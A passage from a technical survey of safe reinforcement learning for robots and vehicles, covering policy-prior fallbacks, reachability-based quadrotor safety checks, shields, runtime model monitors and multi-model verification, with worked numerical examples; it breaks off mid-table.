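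In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present *SOOPER*, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy and uses it as a fallback. Engineers obtain this policy from a simulator or old data. SOOPER needs neither a grid nor a Lyapunov function. Wendl and colleagues note that the 2017 pendulum method requires someone to reset the system at every time step, whereas SOOPER resets only between episodes.

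SOOPER assigns penalties to unsafe events and requires the expected total, with later penalties counting for less, to stay below a limit. Before each exploratory action, the algorithm adds the penalties so far to a pessimistic estimate of those that will follow if it takes the action and then hands control to the cautious policy. With a limit of 10 and penalties of 6 so far, it would allow an action with an estimate of 3. If the estimate were 5, the cautious policy would take over.

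The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm, a well-calibrated model and a cautious policy that is safe. In practice, the model is a set of neural networks, and SOOPER uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty, though networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Wendl and colleagues report that this measure worked reliably in their experiments, but SOOPER has no step that checks it during exploration.

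SOOPER stayed within its budget on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. The researchers then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and kept to the budget. How much of the budget a collision with a tyre used depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used little, which is a looser standard than requiring that a pendulum never fall.

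They also deliberately violated one of the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes Gaussian noise that acts directly on the next state, but they added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to the actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER still stayed within its budget on all five tasks. The researchers attribute this to fallback policies cautious enough to stay safe under the noise, so the most important assumption to test is that the fallback is safe.

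Safe data could test the pessimistic estimate. Whenever the cautious policy takes over, someone could record the cost that follows and compare it with the estimate. The estimate bounds an average, so the test would need many takeovers. But in the two tasks where the researchers counted takeovers, they became rarer as SOOPER learned. Evidence about the cautious policy would therefore accumulate more slowly as the exploratory policy moved further from it.

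## A quadrotor that checks its safety model in flight

Most of the methods so far could have exposed a false assumption by comparing a prediction with its outcome, but their exploration algorithms never did so. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison part of the safety system. A quadrotor learned to fly while a program kept checking whether the forces on the vehicle agreed with the model behind its certified safe set. If they no longer agreed, a safety controller took over and steered the vehicle away. The method builds on *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu and colleagues, 2014).

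### Safety as a game

The method divides the vehicle's motion into a known and an unknown part:

$$\dot x=f(x,u,d(x))$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state $x$ changes, and $u$ is the controller's command. The engineers know the function $f$. The *disturbance* $d(x)$ stands for everything $f$ leaves out, such as wind. They assume that at each state $x$, $d(x)$ lies within a set $\hat D(x)$, the disturbance bound.

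*Reachability analysis* finds the states from which a controller could keep the vehicle safe forever, even if the disturbance always took the most harmful value in its bound. It treats the problem as a game between the two. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer, with negative values after a collision. The controller maximizes the smallest value of $l$ over the whole future, and the disturbance minimizes it. If both play perfectly, the result is

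$$V(x)=\min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \max_{\text{control}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ l(x(t))$$

The certified safe set contains every state with $V(x)\ge 0$.

In a made-up example, full thrust accelerates a quadrotor upwards at 5 m/s², and the disturbance can add or subtract up to 1.5 m/s². In the worst case, the quadrotor can brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it needs about 0.57 metres to stop when falling at 2 m/s. From a height of 1 metre, it would stop 0.43 metres above the floor, so $V$ is 0.43. From 0.5 metres, it could hit the floor, so that state is outside the safe set.

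As long as $V(x)$ is above zero, the learning program can send any command. At the boundary, the safety controller overrides it with the command that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance. The method therefore works with any learning algorithm, and the learner's actions don't have to be certified separately.

### A bound fitted to flight data

The safe set may be too small to learn in if the bound is too wide, and the bound may leave out forces that occur if it is too narrow. Fisac and colleagues therefore fit the bound to flight data. Their program subtracts the known model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration, which gives a noisy measurement of the disturbance at that state. A GP uses these measurements to estimate the disturbance's mean and standard deviation at every state. The bound is the 95% interval, and the program computes $V$ from it.

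The program also refits the kernel's hyperparameters with each new batch of data. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided such refitting for safety when tuning controllers, but here the in-flight check gives some protection against a bad fit.

The 95% applies to each state separately, but the vehicle passes through many states. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues calculate how wide the intervals must be to contain the unknown function everywhere at once. In one example, they needed a multiplier of 4.73 for a 90% chance of this on a grid of 15,129 state–action pairs, compared with about 2.15 for a single pair. Their safe set still covered 74.6% of the true one, while an older method covered 51.3%, even though they gave it a Lipschitz constant computed from the true dynamics.

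The guarantee assumes that the GP's prior is right. Oh and colleagues also tried three kernels on a system that violated this assumption, and all three safe sets lay inside the true one. The margin was small for the Matérn kernel, where the largest error they found was 4.30 standard deviations and the multiplier was 4.44. Both examples were simulations with noise-free data, and the method has no check that runs once the safe set is in use.

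### The check

Recomputing the quadrotor's safe set took about two seconds, which is a long time for a vehicle near the ground. Between recomputations, the program checks the existing bound against new readings. It adds them to the GP, keeping the hyperparameters fixed, and obtains an updated mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ for the disturbance at the current state. If the existing bound runs from $d_-$ to $d_+$, the *local safety confidence* is

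$$\lambda(x)=\Phi\left(\frac{d_+-m}{s}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{d_--m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the probability, under the updated GP, that the disturbance lies within the old bound. It equals 95% everywhere when the bound is new. The designer chooses a lower threshold $\lambda_0$, and the learner keeps control only while $V(x)>0$ and $\lambda(x)>\lambda_0$.

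Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s² and the threshold is 0.7. If new readings move the mean from 0 to 1, the confidence falls to 0.83 and the learner keeps control. If they move it to 1.5, the confidence falls to 0.69 and the safety controller takes over, although 1.5 is still inside the bound. These figures use the old standard deviation, a simplification the researchers also made in their flights. The updated standard deviation is smaller, so the safety controller would take over later under the full formula. With an updated value of $s=0.3$, a mean of 1.5 would still give a confidence of 0.95.

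SafeOpt has no such check, and in the earlier example a surprisingly high score led it to certify more settings. On the quadrotor, a surprise in either direction gives the learner less freedom. The result is also a matter of degree, whereas a logical model monitor returns only yes or no.

After a failed check, the safety controller raises $V$ as fast as it can, just as it would at the boundary. Near the floor, this means full thrust. The learner regains control once the vehicle reaches states where the confidence is above the threshold. The GP keeps the readings that lowered the confidence, so it stays low around where they occurred.

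### What holds when the bound is wrong in places

The usual safety proof for reachability analysis requires the disturbance bound to be correct everywhere the vehicle might go. Fisac and colleagues proved that the bound only needs to be correct at every state along one contour line of $V$, where $V$ is pictured as the height of a hill and the edge of the certified safe set is at height zero. A vehicle that starts inside this line can stay inside it forever by using the safety controller whenever it reaches the line. Because the vehicle can't leave without crossing the line, errors in the bound elsewhere don't affect this guarantee.

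Nobody knows in advance which contour line is correct, if any. The researchers therefore define a *global safety confidence*:

$$\gamma(x)=P\big(\text{for some }\alpha\in[0,V(x)],\ d(y)\in\hat D(y)\text{ wherever }V(y)=\alpha\big)$$

If the safety controller takes over as soon as $\gamma$ drops to a chosen threshold, that threshold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle stays safe from then on. But $\gamma$ involves infinitely many states at once, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25. The vehicle has also never visited many of the states in $\gamma$, so the probability depends heavily on the kernel.

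The flights used the local check, which guarantees much less. With probability at least equal to the confidence $\lambda(x)$, the safety controller keeps $V$ from falling at that moment. This guarantee is weakest when it matters most, since a confidence of 0.2 guarantees only a 20% chance that the retreat begins well. The real chance may be higher because some errors are harmless. For example, an unexpected upward push near the floor lowers the confidence but helps the vehicle.

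### Three flights

The safety model described only the quadrotor's altitude $x_1$ and vertical speed $x_2$:

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=k_Tu+g+k_0+d(x)$$

The thrust command $u$ ran from 0 to 1, and $g$ was −9.8 m/s². The researchers found $k_T$ and $k_0$ by placing the vehicle on a scale and measuring how much lighter it became at different thrusts. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle stable sideways. The vehicle had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres while a reinforcement learning program adjusted the feedback gains to make it follow a changing target altitude.

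In the first flight, all the gains started at zero, so the vehicle went into free fall. The bound was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, and neither the check nor the refitting was active. The safety controller applied full thrust at the boundary and stopped the fall just above the floor. For a while it kept interrupting the learner, which slowed learning because the vehicle was not responding to the learner's commands. After about 60 seconds the vehicle roughly followed its target, and it never crashed.

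The second flight tested the check against a bad model. After 10 seconds, the program fitted its first GP bound to only a few data points. Later fits showed that the resulting safe set was too permissive. The vehicle soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, so the confidence dropped and the safety controller repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the ground. The program then fitted a new bound to the first 20 seconds of data, which gave a smaller safe set, and the check did not intervene again. Data from safe flight had exposed an error in the safety model before the vehicle came to harm.

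For the third flight, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor, set the bound to ±2 m/s² by hand and switched off the recomputation. After about 45 seconds, they turned on a fan on the ground that blew sideways and slightly upwards. Staying level in the airflow used some of the vehicle's control authority, which disturbed its vertical motion. Without the check, the vehicle hit the ground several times. With it, the safety controller took over near the floor and kept the vehicle out of the airflow for the rest of the flight, even when the target altitude dropped a second time.

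### Whether the warning comes in time

The check can only react to a disturbance that the vehicle has already met. Suppose the quadrotor in the falling example meets an unexpected downward disturbance of 3 m/s² below a height of 0.8 metres. There it can brake at only 2 m/s², although the model's minimum is 3.5. If it arrives at 1 m/s, it needs 0.25 metres to stop and can easily retreat. If it arrives at 2 m/s, it needs 1 metre and will crash, even if it detects the disturbance instantly. Every earlier reading matched the model, and the state at 0.8 metres was inside the certified safe set.

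The fan experiment was easier than this. The target altitude changed slowly, and the fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, so the readings could change while the quadrotor still had room to climb.

Retreating was also simple, because climbing took the quadrotor out of the airflow. The safety controller chooses its command from $V$, which the program computed with the bound that has just failed the check. In purely vertical flight, a wrong bound is very unlikely to stop the controller from climbing when the vehicle is near the floor, but between two walls, the same kind of error could send a vehicle in the wrong direction.

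Fisac and colleagues do give a formula for how long a bound that is correct now will stay correct:

$$\Delta t=\frac{\text{distance from } d(x) \text{ to the edge of the bound}}{(L_d+L_{\hat D})\,C_f}$$

$L_d$ and $L_{\hat D}$ limit how fast the disturbance and the bound can change from state to state, and $C_f$ limits how fast the state can change. If the disturbance is 1.5 units inside a constant bound, $L_d$ is 5 and $C_f$ is 3, the bound stays correct for at least 0.1 seconds. The rule that triggers the retreat doesn't use this formula. An engineer would have to know $L_d$ to use it. As with LoSBO's slope limit, safe readings can show that a value for $L_d$ is too low but not that it is high enough.

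The GP also treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, an assumption that was false once the fan came on. If it has 20 calm readings from one state and then gets five of −4 m/s², its mean for that state moves only to about −0.8, well inside a bound of ±2. Detection can still be quick, as it was in the fan flight. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest making time an input to the GP, so that old readings count for less.

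### Planning for a disturbance that grows

In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) show that a local reading gives little protection on its own. They simulated a drone among tall buildings, where the wind was stronger lower down. One controller had safe sets computed in advance for different disturbance bounds and switched to whichever matched the latest reading. It violated safety in 48 of 50 runs. Unlike the system of Fisac and colleagues, it did not retreat when a model failed, but both systems detected the wind only when they reached it. A controller that assumed the maximum wind everywhere was always safe but often did not leave its starting area.

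The paper's method assumes that the wind will keep getting stronger during the flight. The drone must always be able to return to a refuge, such as the open sky above the buildings, before the wind reaches its maximum. If the wind disturbance is now 1, its maximum is 4 and it is growing by 0.5 per second, the drone has six seconds to get back. With this method, the drone violated safety in 2% of the runs and came closer to its goals than with either alternative. When a neural network approximated the safe sets, violations rose to 34% of runs, largely because the network was inaccurate.

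The researchers then flew small real drones, simulating wind by adding errors to the position readings. The switching controller crashed in four of five flights, and the new method in none. The method assumes that engineers know the maximum disturbance and how sharply it can change from place to place. In practice, it uses the fastest recent change it has measured, so it could still fail where the wind changes abruptly.

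A quadrotor can also adapt its safe set and keep flying. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima et al., 2026) starts from an existing $V$ and updates it several times a second. In the experiment, a quadrotor had to fly through a narrow passage with a real fan inside. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts, while a version that ignored the wind hit an obstacle every time. However, the researchers simulated the wind sensor and had fitted disturbance bounds for the different fan speeds beforehand. The experiment therefore tested the quadrotor's response to a disturbance its designers had prepared for. It did not test the harder step of discovering that the model was wrong. The method also requires an accurate model of everything except the disturbance, and the researchers updated $V$ in flight only for systems with at most four state variables.

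Other work tests or adjusts the disturbance bound itself. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) sets a quadrotor's bound to the largest disturbance in ten calibration flights. The disturbance never exceeded this bound in eight further flights, but these repeated the same manoeuvre, so they give little evidence that the bound holds for others. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) widens and narrows a robot arm's bound according to its recent errors. The arm stayed within its limit and moved less cautiously than it did with fixed bounds.

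Some newer robots predict the effects of their actions with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from data such as camera images. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat high uncertainty in such a model as a hazard and steer a robot arm away from it. This can prevent harm before any prediction fails, provided the network's uncertainty is high where its predictions are poor. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a check closer to that of Fisac and colleagues, which compares each predicted state with the state the network infers from the next observation. The safety controller becomes more cautious as the errors grow. Both states come from the same network, so if it misses a hazard in the image, the two states can match while the robot is in danger.

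## Shields and the monitors that check their models

The quadrotor's learning program could send any command until the vehicle reached the edge of its safe set or failed a check. A shield instead evaluates each action before it is taken and blocks the unsafe ones. Engineers usually compute the shield in advance from a model that lists a finite set of states and the transitions between them. Some systems add a model monitor, which checks at run time whether the model allows an observed transition.

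### Solving a game for the safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to construct a shield using the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds.

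The engineers write the safety rule as an automaton, a machine that reads the history step by step and enters an error state as soon as the history breaks the rule. They write a second automaton, the *abstraction*, to describe how the environment can respond to each action. For the tank, it specifies how fast the level can rise or fall. It contains no probabilities and leaves out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as how the heater's energy use depends on the level.

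A computer combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if the history ever breaks the safety rule. To solve the game, the computer lists the states where the controller has already lost. It then adds every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller no way to avoid the list, and it repeats this until nothing new qualifies. The states that remain form the winning region $W$. If the game is in state $g$ and the latest observation is $l$, the shield permits the actions

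$$\{a:\ \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$$

where $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows.

The tank's game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, which at 2 litres per second would fill the tank from 94 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in several simulations, including one in which a car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed. The researchers knew how each simulation worked when they wrote its abstraction.

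### An abstraction that leaves something out

The guarantee holds if the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. Including behavior that never occurs only makes the shield more restrictive, but if the abstraction omits even one possible behavior, the shield may permit an unsafe action.

Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second. The shield permits the learner to open it at 93 litres, and if nothing flows out, the level rises to 96, then 99, and then the tank overflows. A harmless observation could have refuted the abstraction much earlier. At 50 litres, one second with the valve open could raise the level to 53, although the abstraction allows at most 52.

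A shield that reads the exact level would respond to it by permitting every action. Alshiekh and colleagues count any history that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. They merge these histories into a single "paradise state", where the controller can no longer lose and the formula above permits every action for the rest of the run. They note that such a history would show that the abstraction is wrong, but the shield raises no alarm. The method also doesn't check beforehand whether the abstraction is complete.

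The shield also affects which errors can be found from the data. If the abstraction is too permissive, the learner will eventually take a wrongly permitted action and produce evidence of the error, though that evidence may be an accident. An abstraction that is too strict reduces performance rather than safety, but the learner cannot discover the error because it never takes the blocked action. For example, an overflow pipe at 99 litres would make it harmless to open the valve at any level, but the shield would prevent the learner from finding this out.

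### Two monitors for a braking car

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives run-time checks from a safety proof. Engineers first describe the controller and the physics together as a program that contains differential equations. They then use a theorem prover to show that no run of this program breaks the safety rule. The proof applies to the real machine only while the machine behaves like the program. ModelPlex turns that condition into arithmetic formulas and proves them correct. At run time, a computer only has to insert the measurements.

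In a made-up example, a car drives towards an obstacle at 10 m/s. According to the model, the car can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and the controller decides once a second.

The *controller monitor* checks whether the model permits the chosen action. If the car accelerates for one second, it covers 11 metres and reaches 12 m/s, then needs another 14.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore permits acceleration only if the obstacle is more than 25.4 metres away. Otherwise it replaces the action with one the engineers have proved safe, such as braking.

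The model monitor checks whether the last transition was possible under the model. Suppose the model predicts that after one second of braking, a car will be travelling at 5 m/s and will have covered 7.5 metres. On an icy road, the car might instead be travelling at 7 m/s after 8.5 metres. No run of the model leads to that state, even allowing for some measurement error, so the monitor reports a violation. In ModelPlex, a fail-safe controller then takes over. Mitsch and Platzer add that engineers should revise the model if violations are frequent.

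Whether the monitor detects the ice in time depends on how far away the obstacle is. The car takes about 16.7 metres to stop on the ice, so it avoids an obstacle that was 20 metres away when it began to brake. If the obstacle was 11 metres away, the model predicted that braking would be enough, but the car will crash even though the monitor detects the ice after one second. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the system may already be unsafe when the model monitor reacts. They therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before each action whether a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe. As with the bounds in earlier methods, engineers have to supply the limit, and safe driving can't confirm it.

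Only the model monitor tests the model, and only in conditions the car has met. The controller monitor takes the model for granted.

### Releasing the learner when the model fails

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine the controller monitor and the model monitor in an algorithm called Justified Speculative Control (JSC). Let $CM(a,s)$ mean that the controller monitor permits action $a$ in state $s$, and let $MM(s_{i-1},a_{i-1},s_i)$ mean that the last transition fits the model. The learner may choose action $a$ in state $s_i$ if

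$$CM(a,s_i)\quad\text{or}\quad\text{not } MM(s_{i-1},a_{i-1},s_i)$$

JSC acts as a shield as long as the observed transitions fit the model. After a transition that doesn't fit, the learner may take any action. The safety theorem assumes that the model describes the environment accurately. Under that assumption, the learner never leaves the safe region and the model monitor never reports a violation, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens after a violation.

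Fulton and Platzer defend the release on the grounds that the list of permitted actions depends on a proof, which depends on the model. Once an observation refutes the model, the proof no longer justifies the restriction. Keeping the restriction could even do harm. If a car's brakes have failed completely, a shield that permits only braking prevents the learner from steering onto the verge.

However, this removes the learner's protection when it probably has little relevant experience. A refuted model can still be a good guide, even though no action is proven safe after a failed check, including the fail-safe braking in ModelPlex. On the icy road, braking works worse than predicted but is still far better than accelerating, and a learner that has never driven on ice may not know that. JSC also releases the learner after a harmless surprise, such as brakes that work better than the model predicts.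 The quadrotor's check reacted to harmless surprises too, but it made the vehicle retreat.

At every step, JSC decides whether to restrict the learner using only the latest transition. On the icy road, the learner would be free after each second of braking and restricted again after each second of coasting at a constant speed, which fits the model. The algorithm never revises the model or records that it has failed. The data update only the learner's estimates of which actions earn a reward.

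Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. They compared JSC with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The model was accurate in one experiment but not in the other, where the distance between the cars jumped by two units in 5% of the steps. The table shows how the policies performed from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

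| Environment and method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random jumps, JSC | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random jumps, ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

JSC prevented nearly all the crashes, but it fell too far behind the leading car from about 96% of the starting states. The paper's text says that JSC fell too far behind less often than ordinary Q-learning, but its results show the opposite.

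The random jumps are a mild test of the release rule. They did not change the physics of braking and accelerating, so each failure lasted one step, and the restrictions were correct again when they returned. A two-unit jump is also unlikely to cause a crash when the policy usually drops far back. Fulton and Platzer did not test a lasting error, such as weak brakes.

They tried a variant that, after a release, rewards the learner for returning to states that fit the model. With jumps in half of all steps, the variant crashed from 34 starting states, compared with 41 for the original. The counts were 16 and 18 with jumps in a quarter of the steps, and 2 and 3 with jumps in 5%. These differences could be due to chance. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer call acting well under one accurate model "ultimately insufficient" and turn to methods that use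 several candidate models.

### A simulator that contradicted the model

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) had to decide what to do when the model monitor would report violations almost everywhere. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, they studied a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following their rules never hits the car ahead. They wrote their model from the published specification of the task, but the simulator did not follow it. In the simulator's default setting, for example, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when it "braked".

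Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose actions controlled acceleration directly, but other differences between the simulator and the model remained. In early experiments, the two differed so often that JSC would have switched off its shield in most of the state space.

They therefore replaced the model monitor with a looser check of whether the car is in a state from which the proof says it can stay safe. Let $x$ and $v$ be its position and speed, and let $b$ be its weakest possible braking. For the car ahead, $x'$ and $v'$ are the position and speed, and $b'$ is the strongest possible braking. With $L$ as the length of a car, the main condition is

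$$x+\frac{v^2}{2b}+L\ <\ x'+\frac{v'^2}{2b'}$$

This means the car could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. The researchers had to loosen the check further because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, and JSC would have released the network each time.

The tests used 1,000 starting states that satisfied the condition, and in each test the car ahead made an emergency stop. The network crashed in 99.6% of the runs without a shield and in none with JSC. Hard braking by the car ahead was rare in training, so the network had not learned to respond to it.

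This result supports the objection to releasing the learner. The original rule would have removed the shield in most states because the model was wrong in some respects, but the shield prevented every crash when it stayed on. The model's errors evidently mattered little for the decision to brake.

However, the looser check is a much weaker test of the model because it doesn't compare predictions with outcomes. In the icy-road example with the obstacle 20 metres away, the car has 11.5 metres left after one second of braking and, according to the model, needs 4.9 metres to stop. The check passes, and the weak brakes go undetected. With the obstacle 11 metres away, the car has only 2.5 metres left after one second. The check then fails, and JSC releases the learner just in front of the obstacle.

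Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with more emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs from randomly chosen starts, but a verification tool found 11,059 regions of inputs in which the network broke the rules from the proof. When the researchers simulated an example from each region, 4,852 crashed in normal traffic and 8,713 crashed with a car braking ahead.

In 221 of these cases the car crashed even if it braked at once, which the proof had ruled out. The crashes occurred because the simulator computed the cars' motion in coarse time steps, and they disappeared with finer steps. The researchers generally treated their model as right and the simulator as wrong, but they acknowledge that this isn't always justified. A failed check shows only that the model and the simulator don't match. With a real car, the error would have to be in the model or the measurements.

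### Shields that learn their model

A system can use its observations to correct a wrong model instead of only reacting to it. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) did this for traffic lights in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*. Their shield could override the light controller to keep queues short, a goal about average performance rather than a strict safety rule. A program counted what happened after each action in each state, estimated each outcome's probability from the counts, and regularly computed a new shield. If there are three possible outcomes and each count starts at 1, seven observations of the same outcome raise its estimated probability to 8/10.

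The engineers still had to list the possible outcomes, and the counts can't reveal an outcome missing from that list. The shield also affects its own data. If it always gives the north–south road a green light in some state, it collects no data on giving the other road a green light there.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that builds a shield without starting from a model. The program records the learner's action sequences and their outcomes as a tree, then merges branches that seem to behave alike. If an action caused an accident in one branch, the shield also blocks it in the branches merged with that one.

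The researchers ran into the filtering problem. The standard merging algorithm treats two branches as alike unless the data contradict this, so early in training it often labelled safe actions as unsafe, and the shield blocked exploration that the learner needed. The researchers changed the algorithm to merge branches only after a long matching record, and they let the learner take any action it had not yet tried. In their experiments, this shield significantly reduced the number of accidents during training, but it can't prevent the first accident of a new kind. A mistaken merge that makes a safe action look dangerous may also persist, because the learner stops trying the action there.

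More recent work represents missing data as uncertainty. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a model in which every transition probability is an interval. Their monitor receives noisy observations, for example of vehicles near a runway where an aircraft is about to land. It reports the highest collision risk that any probabilities within the intervals allow.

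This model gives surprising data more weight than expected data, whereas a GP with fixed settings weights both the same. Suppose the interval for the probability of moving to a particular state runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and the algorithm can give its earlier data the weight of 10 observations or of 100. It uses the larger weight when new data agree with the interval and the smaller one when they don't. If 6 of 10 new transitions lead to that state, the new data fall outside the interval, so the algorithm uses the smaller weight and the upper end rises to 0.45. With the larger weight, it would have risen only to 0.33.

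The algorithm can collect more runs in parts of the model where the risk is still unclear because it learns from simulation, where accidents do no harm and no shield restricts the data. In one test, some parts of the system were extremely unlikely to appear in the data. The probability intervals there stayed wide and the monitor overestimated the risk, while a model with single probabilities instead of intervals sometimes badly underestimated it. If a shield kept a real machine out of a region, the intervals there would stay wide too, and the missing data would count as a reason for caution.

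Skurka and colleagues still assume engineers know the relevant states and the possible transitions. When they withheld some state variables, their convergence guarantee no longer applied. In one such test, based on the game snakes and ladders, the monitor clearly underestimated the risk for some runs.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that adds a shield to a standard reinforcement learning program with a few lines of code. The shield calculates the probability that each action will eventually lead to harm and permits actions whose probability is below a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one. Users normally have to supply the model of the environment, which Pranger and Könighofer call a "formidable challenge". For a collection of grid worlds, TempestPy generates the model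 from the environment's code, so the two match by construction.

In one of these worlds, the learner crosses slippery tiles near lava and slips sideways with a probability of 0.1. The shields kept it far enough from the lava to prevent most accidents, whereas an unshielded learner kept falling in throughout training. On a real floor, this probability could be wrong, and the paper describes no check for this. The shield would not hide the error as long as the robot could still cross slippery tiles far from any hazard, but someone would have to count the slips there. Thirty slips in 100 steps, for example, would show that 0.1 was too low.

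## Ruling out candidate models with actions that are safe under all of them

Justified Speculative Control had a single model, and when that model failed, the learner was free to take any action. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* presents *model update learning*, an algorithm that starts with several models. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and the algorithm removes a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. It can also choose safe actions specifically to refute a model, whereas other methods check their models incidentally.

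### A set of verified models

Engineers prepare the set of candidate models before the system starts. Each candidate contains equations for the environment, rules for the controller, a safety requirement, and a computer-checked proof that the rules keep the system safe if the equations are true. The engineers derive a controller monitor and a model monitor from each candidate.

Writing a separate proof for every candidate would be slow, so Fulton and Platzer provide templates that change the equations, the controller's rules and the proof together. One template replaces an unknown constant, such as the strength of a car's brakes, with a number. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and makes the robot keep clear of the whole circle. Another needs no initial model. It searches for linear equations that fit recorded data, then constructs a controller and a proof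 for them.

The algorithm itself is a short loop. Once the system has taken an action, the program compares the result with every model and keeps only the models whose monitors accept it:

$$M_i=\{m\in M_{i-1}:\ MM_m(s_{i-1},a_{i-1},s_i)\}$$

It then lists the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models permit:

$$A_i=\{a:\ CM_m(a,s_i)\text{ for every } m\in M_i\}$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning program picks an action from this list. The system carries it out, the program updates its estimates from the new state and the reward, and the loop repeats.

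Suppose three candidate models of a car's brakes give decelerations of 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At 10 m/s the car must at first keep about 16.7 metres from any obstacle, the distance it would need to stop with the weakest brakes. It then brakes for one second on an empty road, which is safe under all three models. The models predict speeds of 7, 6 and 5 m/s, and the car slows to 6. This rules out all but the middle model, so the required distance falls to 12.5 metres.

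### What safety requires

The safety theorem has two conditions. The initial set must contain a true model, meaning one whose equations fit everything the environment does, and every state must have at least one action that all the remaining models permit.

Under these conditions the system never reaches an unsafe state. The true model's monitor accepts every real transition, so the program never deletes that model. Every action the learner takes must therefore satisfy the true model's controller monitor, and the proof attached to that model shows that such actions are safe. The false models in the set can only add restrictions.

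The condition about available actions can fail even if each model allows at least one action. For example, a car might have one model that predicts a pedestrian is about to step into the road, so only braking is safe, and another that predicts the truck behind cannot stop in time, so braking is unsafe. No action would be safe under both models.

### Choosing actions on which the models disagree

The basic algorithm deletes a false model only if the learner happens to take an action that exposes it. An active version looks for such actions. Each model also has a function that predicts the next state. If two models predict different next states for a permitted action, at most one of them can be right, so taking that action is certain to delete at least one model. A setting called the *elimination rate* determines how often the learner must take an informative action.

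A trial is a good test here when two models confidently predict different results for it. The information criterion for Gaussian processes instead gave a low value to trials where the model was already confident.

Fulton and Platzer also prove conditions under which only the true model remains in the set. An action is *separating* for a false model if every remaining model permits it and its result would contradict that false model but not the true one. The theorem assumes that the number of actions is finite, that the true model is in the set, and that every state offers a separating action for every false model. Under these assumptions, the active algorithm eventually deletes all the false models with probability 1. For example, with three false models and an elimination rate of 0.2, it would need at most 15 steps on average.

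The requirement that *every* state offer a separating action is very strong, and a footnote in the paper gives a case where the active algorithm gets stuck without it. The system is a single number $x$ that must never become negative. At time zero, the controller sets $x$ to either 0 or 1, and it can't intervene again. From then on $x$ changes at a rate $F$, for which there are three candidates:

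| Candidate | $x$ after one second, starting from 1 | $x$ after one second, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $F=0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $F=5$ | 6 | 5 |
| $F=x$ | 2.72 | 0 |

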